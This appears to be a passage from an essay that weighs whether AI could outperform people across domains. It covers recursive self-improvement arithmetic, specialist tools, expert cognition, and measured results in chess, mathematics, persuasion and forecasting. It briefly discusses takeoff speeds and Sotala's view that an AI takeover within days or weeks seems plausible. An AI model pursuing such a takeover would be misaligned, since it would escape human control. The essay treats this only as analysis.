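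Good also expected that designing such a machine would require a deeper understanding of the human brain or human thought. Yet Genewein and colleagues attribute AI's recent success to scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. If they are right, brilliant design matters less than Good assumed, and a brilliant designer might still have to wait for more chips to become available.

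Their figures give a rough idea of how much a better programmer could speed up AI progress. They estimate that the computing power effectively available to AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. These factors multiply to about 11. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three, and the total would rise to about 34. That would be a big change, but the other two factors depend on factories and investors.

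Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, turns this dependence into a general objection. Nearly all people and machines already help advance the economy, and improving machines is part of that work, so asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends in growth and hardware justify scepticism. The objection is strong for chips but weaker for algorithms, because a better algorithm can run on existing computers.

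A system can also improve without rewriting its own code. AlphaZero's design stayed the same throughout its training, and it got better by learning from games it played against itself. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, in which people today know far more than their distant ancestors mainly because they inherit books and tools. They add division of labour as another way to improve, noting that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm. An AI that left useful tools, proofs and simulations for its successors would help them in many domains, which makes the spread beyond software more plausible.

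### When the cycle speeds up and when it fades

A small model shows what the recursion argument needs. Suppose AI systems do all the research on their successors, and the research goes twice as fast whenever their ability doubles. Suppose also that each doubling takes r times as much effort as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the first doubling takes 12 months, then the next doubling after n of them takes

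12 × (r/2)ⁿ months

The table gives the months needed for each of the first five doublings, which together make the system 32 times as able.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 |
| r = 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| r = 3 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 158 |
| r = 1.5, but a tenth of the research cannot speed up | 12 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 49 |

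Growth speeds up only if r is below 2. At r = 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 48 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the literal meaning of a "singularity". At r = 2, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady. At r = 3, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster, and ten doublings take 113 years.

In the last row, a tenth of the original research time is spent on things that greater ability cannot shorten, such as waiting for an experiment or for a factory to make a chip. Growth speeds up until the fourth doubling and then slows, and the seventh doubling takes nearly 16 months. With noisy data, the early part of this row would look a lot like the start of an explosion. Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to follow this kind of S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would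 begin.

The model starts after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of his chapter on the subject, gives his three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). Even the top row of the table, where growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, would count as moderate. A fast takeoff would need a much shorter first doubling as well as a low r.

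Nobody has a reliable value for r, partly because "ability" has no agreed unit. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in computing power could produce either exponential or merely linear growth in what AI can do. They also suggest that evaluation may be one of the most plausible practical barriers. A system that invents a new training method has to find out whether the result is better, and if good tests don't appear as fast as new methods, the cycle may stall or make things worse. This would affect some domains far more than others, since code is much easier to test than negotiating skill.

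A weak form of the cycle already exists. AI helps researchers write code, design chips and create training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. But Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun. In METR's investigation at Anthropic, the most direct measurement so far, models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, while staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if about half of the work sped up 12-fold.

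A rise to 1.9 times the old rate is a large effect, but it is not yet evidence of a runaway cycle. In a runaway cycle, each generation of models would raise the rate again, and an 11-week investigation is too short to show whether this happens. "But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?", in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also answers "It isn't clear" and treats a chain of ever-smarter AIs as one possibility among several.

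### Writing or borrowing a specialist

A system does not have to be good at chess if it can run Stockfish. This suggests a route to other domains that involves no improvement in the system itself:

1. In a given domain, some program could outperform people.
2. The system can write that program, train it or find an existing one.
3. The system knows when to use the program and what to do with its output.
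4. So the system and its program together outperform people in that domain.

Chess easily meets these conditions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that plays far better than Carlsen is no longer even difficult to create. One method can also work in several domains. AlphaZero's builders used the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

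Protein folding shows that this route is powerful but depends on existing data. Finding the shape of a new protein used to require making a quantity of it, examining it with X-rays and painstakingly interpreting the results. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, now predicts the shape directly. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, so even the best programmer imaginable could not have trained it in 1970, when the data did not exist.

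Training a system in a domain also requires some way to tell good output from bad. A program that recommends which of two peace treaties to sign would be hard to train, because there have been few comparable treaties and nobody knows what would have happened under the alternatives. Some tasks are hard to divide into questions for a specialist program. A negotiator's skill lies largely in noticing what matters to the other side during the conversation, and somebody who could state the right question for a program might already have solved most of the problem.

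People can also run Stockfish and other specialist programs, so using such tools gives a superintelligent system a lasting advantage only where it makes programs that people cannot get or uses programs much faster than people can.

### What experts have in common

A third argument comes from research on human experts. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, looked at how people become good at things in order to estimate how far machines might surpass them. The argument has this structure:

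1. Expertise in any domain consists mainly of recognising patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next.
2. Machines can do both on a larger scale than people.
3. The domain provides enough feedback, or enough recorded examples, for a machine to learn the right patterns.
4. So a machine can surpass human experts in that domain.

Sotala takes one example from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a fire officer's crew sprayed water on what appeared to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The officer felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed his feeling to extrasensory perception. According to Klein, he had compared the scene with the many fires he remembered and noticed that it didn't match.

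When experts meet a situation they don't recognise, they simulate it mentally. Mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, a limit Klein suspected was set by working memory. One professor used three variables, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main error was expecting the government to close unproductive factories faster than it did. Computer models can have thousands of variables, but Sotala acknowledges in the paper's 2016 preprint that combining many kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take far more memory and computing power than such models use.

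Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament is the best evidence that a general skill can work across unfamiliar subjects. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test or Greece leaving the European Union. Most of the best forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. On a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" every time gives 0.5, they scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They broke each question into parts, looked up what they needed and combined many considerations, all of which a machine could do in parallel.

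Some domains offer much less to learn. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and accountants perform well, while parole officers, court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never learn the answer. Software is more like weather forecasting in this respect, so success at software is weak evidence about how a machine would do as a parole officer.

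Feedback isn't enough if a domain contains no useful patterns. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave the example that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could have said how. Yet a domain may look unpredictable only because of the limits of people's current methods. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. By 2015, programs using Facebook "likes" could judge people's personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

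Researchers disagree about how much real-world practice a machine would need. Sotala argues that recordings offer a great deal of feedback. Chess players learn by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and a machine could similarly test its understanding of people against millions of online conversations. But Genewein and colleagues note that watching others may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose recordings show that negotiators who threaten to walk out get better deals. They may have made the threat because they already had another offer, which the recordings don't show. A machine that copied the threat without another offer would do badly.

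Sotala also describes how a machine could go from software to other fields. It might first specialise in programming and theoretical computer science, which it can learn without much contact with the outside world, and then use those skills to improve itself so that it could run larger simulations and learn faster. Sotala concludes that even takeovers within days or weeks "seem to remain within the range of plausibility". This conclusion rests on the lack of any known minimum time, which gives little reason to expect such takeovers.

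Computers have advantages over brains that do not depend on the domain. The table shows the advantages Genewein and colleagues list and something each advantage leaves out.

| Advantage | What it allows | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Fast processing | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Quicker results from physical experiments |
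| Large memory | Memorising much of the internet | Judgement about which parts are reliable |
| Freedom from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer | The better computer |
| Exact copying | Thousands of trained experts as soon as there is one | The first expert |
| Shared experience | Every copy learning from what one copy did | Copies with different blind spots |

AISafety.info argues that these advantages together would make an advanced AI less like one genius than like a hive of thousands or millions of them. This is a fair description of copying a system that is already a genius. But these advantages widen an existing lead much more reliably than they create one, because copying a system that is bad at something produces thousands of systems that are bad at it, unless they can improve by comparing results.

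Some human limitations may be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can send everything it knows may never need to summarise it. Language models seem to have picked up many human abstractions from text, but it is unclear whether they have picked up enough.

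### "Ability is not a single line"

A common objection to all three arguments is that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can simply be "more intelligent" than people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly is a well-known proponent. Yudkowsky answers this and several other objections in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the parable about Mr. Humman, an amateur who considers himself a top-tier chess player.

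In the story, Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, who beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman isn't troubled. He says some players are better at forks and others at skewers, so a single number cannot capture a person's chess ability. A young woman called Tessa replies that it doesn't need to. She imagines comparing Humman with Mr. Neumann, the town's best player, in every possible position, and drawing an arrow for each to show whose move would be better and by how much. About 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann.

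Suppose that in a 40-move game Neumann's choice is better than Humman's by a tenth of a pawn on 36 moves and worse by the same amount on the other 4. Neumann ends up 3.2 pawns ahead, slightly more than the value of a knight, so Humman loses even though he is better at some things. Tessa adds that if having different strengths made comparison impossible, Humman could not claim to be smarter than a squirrel either.

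One reader of the story pointed to research by DeepMind on circular results, like those of KataGo, its attacker and the amateur. Such circles are common among players of similar skill but become rarer near perfect play, so they would not help Humman beat Assi. Another reader imagined two chess programs that never make a losing mistake. The first sets traps and beats nearly everybody, while the second offers a draw whenever the position is level. If chess is a draw with perfect play, neither can lose, yet the first would have a far higher rating, so even perfect play does not determine a player's place on the line.

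The arrows are a good answer to the claim that comparison is meaningless, but they don't establish general superiority, which requires the arrows to agree across all domains. Tessa's evidence that they agree is that people who are good at chess tend to do well at other mental tasks too. Sotala's preprint gives stronger evidence of the same kind. In a long study of people in the top 1% for ability, 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population.

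Skill in one domain is a weaker sign of skill in others for machines than for people. A person who played chess as well as Stockfish would probably be clever in other ways, but Stockfish can only play chess. Language models have a more even range of abilities, yet in late 2026 they win programming contests and fail at much ordinary engineering. One therefore has to check in each domain whether a machine outperforms people, while the parable simply assumes that a superintelligence would do so in all of them.

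### No free lunch, and the case for specialists

Humman has also heard of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. Roughly, they mean that no method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. For example, a forecaster who has seen two sunny days might predict a third. If every sequence of sun and rain were equally likely, this prediction would be right half the time, and so would a prediction of rain.

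The real world has regularities. Sunny days tend to follow sunny days, for example, and a forecaster who knows this will do better than one who doesn't. Tessa's example is a bet of ten dollars against ten million that the charge of the electron will be the same tomorrow. The bet loses in some logically possible worlds, but anyone in this one should take it. If the theorems applied to chess in the way Humman wants, she says, he would be no better at it than a five-year-old. Her reply also holds outside chess, because it depends only on the world having regularities, and people's success at learning shows that it does.

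Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, make a better argument from the same theorems. A system that devotes limited resources to a few tasks should outperform one that divides the same resources among many. Training on several tasks at once can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity, an effect called negative transfer. They conclude that different AIs should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

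This supports a comparison between two machines with equal resources, but is little help in comparing a machine with a person. If a system had a million times a person's resources and divided them equally among 10,000 domains, it would still have 100 times a person's resources for each. It might lose to a specialist machine in every domain and still beat every human specialist. How much skill the extra resources would add is a separate question, and the answer surely varies by domain.

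The same paper argues that human intelligence isn't general either, because evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, and that even Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose 2019 definition of intelligence is close to the paper's, also describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

If human abilities are narrow, an AI that matches people will not necessarily be able to do everything. Narrow abilities should also be easier to surpass, so this is not evidence that people will stay ahead. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Such a system could in time outperform people at everything, so they disagree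 with the usual picture mostly about how to build it. They favour combining specialists, which is close to the tool route.

### If people can already think anything

Another objection is that people have already reached the highest kind of intelligence. A machine is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, as a person with pencil and paper can. Humman concludes that nothing could be smarter than he is, because he could simulate it.

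Tessa replies that an unprogrammed computer chip is also universal in this sense, and so is a computer from 1945. A person simulating a smarter thinker would also be hopelessly slow. If a language model has a trillion weights and needs one multiplication per weight to produce a word, a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 32,000 years for each word and would learn very little about the subject.

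In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk used the idea of universality to defend the view that human brains are general, not to argue that machines cannot surpass people. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that, even if brains are approximately universal, people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is convincing, and the same limits apply to machines. Universality concerns what a thinker could do with unlimited time, so it does not settle what a superintelligent system could do before anyone else.

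### If a weaker partner always helps

After losing, Humman offers to join Assi in games for teams of two. Each would cover the other's weaknesses, he explains, and David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage proves that the stronger player would benefit. Ricardo's law says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything. Tessa illustrates it with these numbers:

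| | Time to make a sausage | Time to make a bun |
|---|---|---|
| Country without machines | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Country with machines | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If the two countries trade one sausage for one bun, the country without machines gets a bun for 60 minutes of work instead of 120. The country with machines gets a sausage for one minute of work instead of two. Both gain, although the country with machines is at least 30 times as productive at everything.

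The law assumes that trading costs less than it saves. If one country were on Mars, the rocket fuel would cost far more than the sausages, and if some of the sausages were rotten, checking them might take longer than making new ones. Assi would take longer to explain a chess problem to Humman than to solve it, and would then have to check the answer. Correspondence chess suggests the same about people and engines. Whether this holds for other work depends on how hard it is to explain the task and check the result, and both are usually easier for a delivery than for a chess move.

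Comparative advantage applies even when one side is worse at everything, so it gives a reason to think that people might still have work, but it cannot show that they will remain better than machines at some tasks. One reader of the parable thought the argument would hold for years or even decades while people and AI work side by side. That is reasonable as long as computing power is scarce and more valuable for other tasks.

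Comparative advantage does not guarantee that the work left for people would pay enough to live on. In the example, an hour of labour in the country without machines buys what the other country makes in one minute. Tessa says people would probably find jobs for ants if ants could talk and trade, but only because human engineers cannot build better ants that work for nothing. If running a machine for that minute costs less than feeding a person for an hour, an employer would choose the machine.

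## What has been measured in other domains

By late 2026, researchers had compared AI directly with people in several domains besides software. Chess and mathematics give the clearest results, because a game has a definite result and a proof is either valid or not. In persuasion, forecasting and research, it is harder to tell who did better, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure performance.

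### Chess without an engine

A general language model playing without an engine is a good test of whether general ability brings chess skill, and in 2025 it brought rather little. Of the models tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, did better than the average Chess.com player, whose rating is about 611. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, also ranked models that year, giving them only text and no way to check whether a move was legal. Chessdom (2025) reported that o3 came first in Kaggle's ranking with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok at 1395.

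Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested newer models. They had each model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths and converted the results into ratings on Lichess's scale.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a small model trained for chess | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
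| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

Gemini would score about one point in 22 games against the median grandmaster, according to the Elo formula. With only 32 games per model, the ratings could easily be off by 100 points, but Gemini would still be far below the median grandmaster. In ordinary positions, Gemini's preferred move lowered its expected win rate by 10% or more about 11% of the time. At that rate, it would make four or five such mistakes in a 40-move game. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may play better.

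These models are far stronger than a casual player but clearly weaker than a master. Chess has become a public test that companies have a reason to train for, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' improvement comes from general ability. Google runs the Kaggle competition, and its own Gemini 3 models led the chess leaderboard in February 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026).

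QUEEN shows how much specialist training can add. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the neural network of Leela Chess Zero and trained the combination to explain its moves. It ended up almost 500 points above Gemini, although the frontier models are about a thousand times as large. When the researchers removed the Leela network at an early stage of training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the figure they give a model that lost every game. The chess knowledge evidently came from the specialist program. (QUEEN's explanations used chess concepts less accurately than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in the opinion of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the judge.)

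### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems collected by Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the test saturated.

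Those two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. The corrections can explain only a small part of such a large rise. The test shows that one system can match specialists in many fields at once, which no single mathematician can do. It doesn't show that AI is better than mathematicians, since the person who wrote each problem already knew how to solve it.

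Open problems are a tougher comparison, because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. By January 2026, however, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had judged that AI solved problem 728 more or less on its own, with no earlier solution known. But Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some had received very little attention, so the number solved is a poor measure of the solver's ability.

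On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. For those, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, one person would need nearly 14 years to check all 722.

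The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude also has a Lean version. Zvi reports in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and he treats the result as proved. Even if the proof holds up, a mathematician and an AI will have produced it together, so it won't be a clean comparison between the two.

### Open-ended research

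Unlike a mathematical problem, where what counts as a solution is fixed in advance, most research requires somebody to decide what to measure and whether the result means anything. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

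Two projects is a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents could carry out the work but were much weaker at the parts that required judgement. This is consistent with METR's assessment of models' proposals for new evaluations.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Its small computer games come with no rules or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

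The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the human baseline number of actions is divided by the system's number and the result is squared, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets only 1%. A very low score can therefore result from inefficient play as well as from failure.

Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, keeps a record of events and passes on the model's moves. A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle at once, so the record has to be selective. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. Its Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features OpenAI designed for managing that record.

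The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models. For comparing a machine with people, the 99.9% score seems at least as relevant, because people also use their own memory and note-taking habits. Even the lower score could be close to human performance, since a system that solved every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 63%. Neither score shows that Astra is much better than people at these games, which were chosen because people find them manageable.

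### Are people already near the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two domains in which they thought people already performed nearly as well as possible. They argued that machines dominate chess because people think slowly, and that speed matters little in most other work. They suggested that much of the remaining error in other domains is due to chance and can't be removed.

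"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions are narrow enough that an AI could beat individual forecasters, or change people's opinions about a tax, without contradicting them.

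### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The table shows how many points further the AI moved people than each group of human persuaders did.

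| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Yet none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. The best moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

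Speed and length, shown in the last row of the table, explain most of this. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups, more claims went with more persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. So speed matters a lot in this domain, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected of most work. It may matter less in speech, because a 294-word message takes about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and few listeners would sit through several.

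In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p.

This does not refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Giving away a pound is an even smaller sacrifice. A real test would have to persuade people to do something that harmed them, which researchers have good reasons not to attempt. But the results count against the idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, because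 an AI raised three times as much as they did.

The advantage was also short-lived. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were strangers who were paid for their attention, and the study did not include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople.

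### Forecasting

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang said he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours.

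The win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, they compete as individuals, and the questions extend only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, so has no obvious motive to play them down.

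Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
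| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is so small that it could easily be due to luck. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots had larger margins on many of the questions they won, according to Metaculus's analysis. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

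The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that one earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections are sound.

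Market prices may explain much of the tie. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the market price it was given. The leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest. On questions that came with a price, both may have added little information beyond it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far, though machines have caught up. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, prematurely counted their forecasting and persuasion predictions among those already falsified or soon to be. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The Metaculus teams had produced no clear winner by then. The best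 bot did finish above six of the ten professionals, though luck plays a large part in individual rankings.

When forecasting bots tie with people, the tie can't show whether people are near the ceiling. The bots should level off around the human level if people are near the ceiling, and keep improving if they aren't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. Daniel Reeves makes the opposing case. He co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% at forecasting sports results and film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched.

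Alexander also estimates how much difference a much better forecaster would make. On his scale, an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He compares the possible gain with past improvements in forecasting and with the gap between engines and people in chess, and gets ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. If an event is going to happen and a prediction market puts it at 50%, the best possible AI would, on average, put it at 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the ceiling. Alexander presents these as rough guesses. If they are anywhere near right, the best possible forecaster would be valuable over thousands of questions, but nobody would notice its advantage on a single question, whereas Stockfish's advantage over a person is obvious in a single game.

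The tests also leave out some of the most useful kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a government adopted it. Forecasts over decades are almost impossible to test. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

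### Physical work

Robots remain much worse than people at everyday manual tasks. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household chores for simulated robots, and the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. People had already completed each chore many times, operating the simulated robots by remote control, to provide training examples. Robots may well have improved since late 2025, but a simulated kitchen is also easier than a real one.

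This would not stop a system from counting as a superintelligence under most definitions, which cover only cognitive tasks, but it would limit what the system could replace. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect their vehicles twice a day, secure the load, make small repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes unload the goods. A system that was brilliant at planning routes but unable to do physical work could do only part of that job, though it could tell a person how to do the rest.

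### The domains compared

The table sets these results beside those for software. "Room" means known room for improvement above the best human performance.

| Domain | Clear score? | Cheap practice? | Room? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engines far ahead of everyone, general models below masters |
| Programming contests | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI ahead of the best finalists |
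| Ordinary software engineering | Partly | Partly | Probably | AI fast but less dependable than a good engineer |
| Mathematical proof | Yes, with Lean | Yes | Yes, open problems | AI producing new results, many still unchecked |
| Open-ended research | No | No | Probably | Authors rejected both AI results |
| Unfamiliar games | Yes | Yes | Little | AI from 0.5% to 62.7% or 99.9% in six months |
| Persuasion by text | Partly | No, it needs people | Yes | AI ahead of debaters and canvassers |
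| Short-term forecasting | Yes | Partly, on past questions | Disputed | AI level with professionals |
| Household chores | Partly | Only in simulation | Unknown | Robots far behind people |

AI has done best where a computer can score attempts and repeat them easily, and worst in research and household work, where it can't. Persuasion is an exception, since the AI won without easy practice, mainly by writing faster. Scoring and easy repetition are also not enough by themselves, since general models have had access to the same clear chess rules as Stockfish and still lose to masters.

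These nine domains are a very small, non-random sample of what people do. Researchers chose most of them because they could measure the results, which favours tasks that machines learn easily. The table leaves out teaching a class, running a company and settling a dispute between neighbours because they have no comparable tests, and those are the domains where the claim about "everything" most needs evidence.
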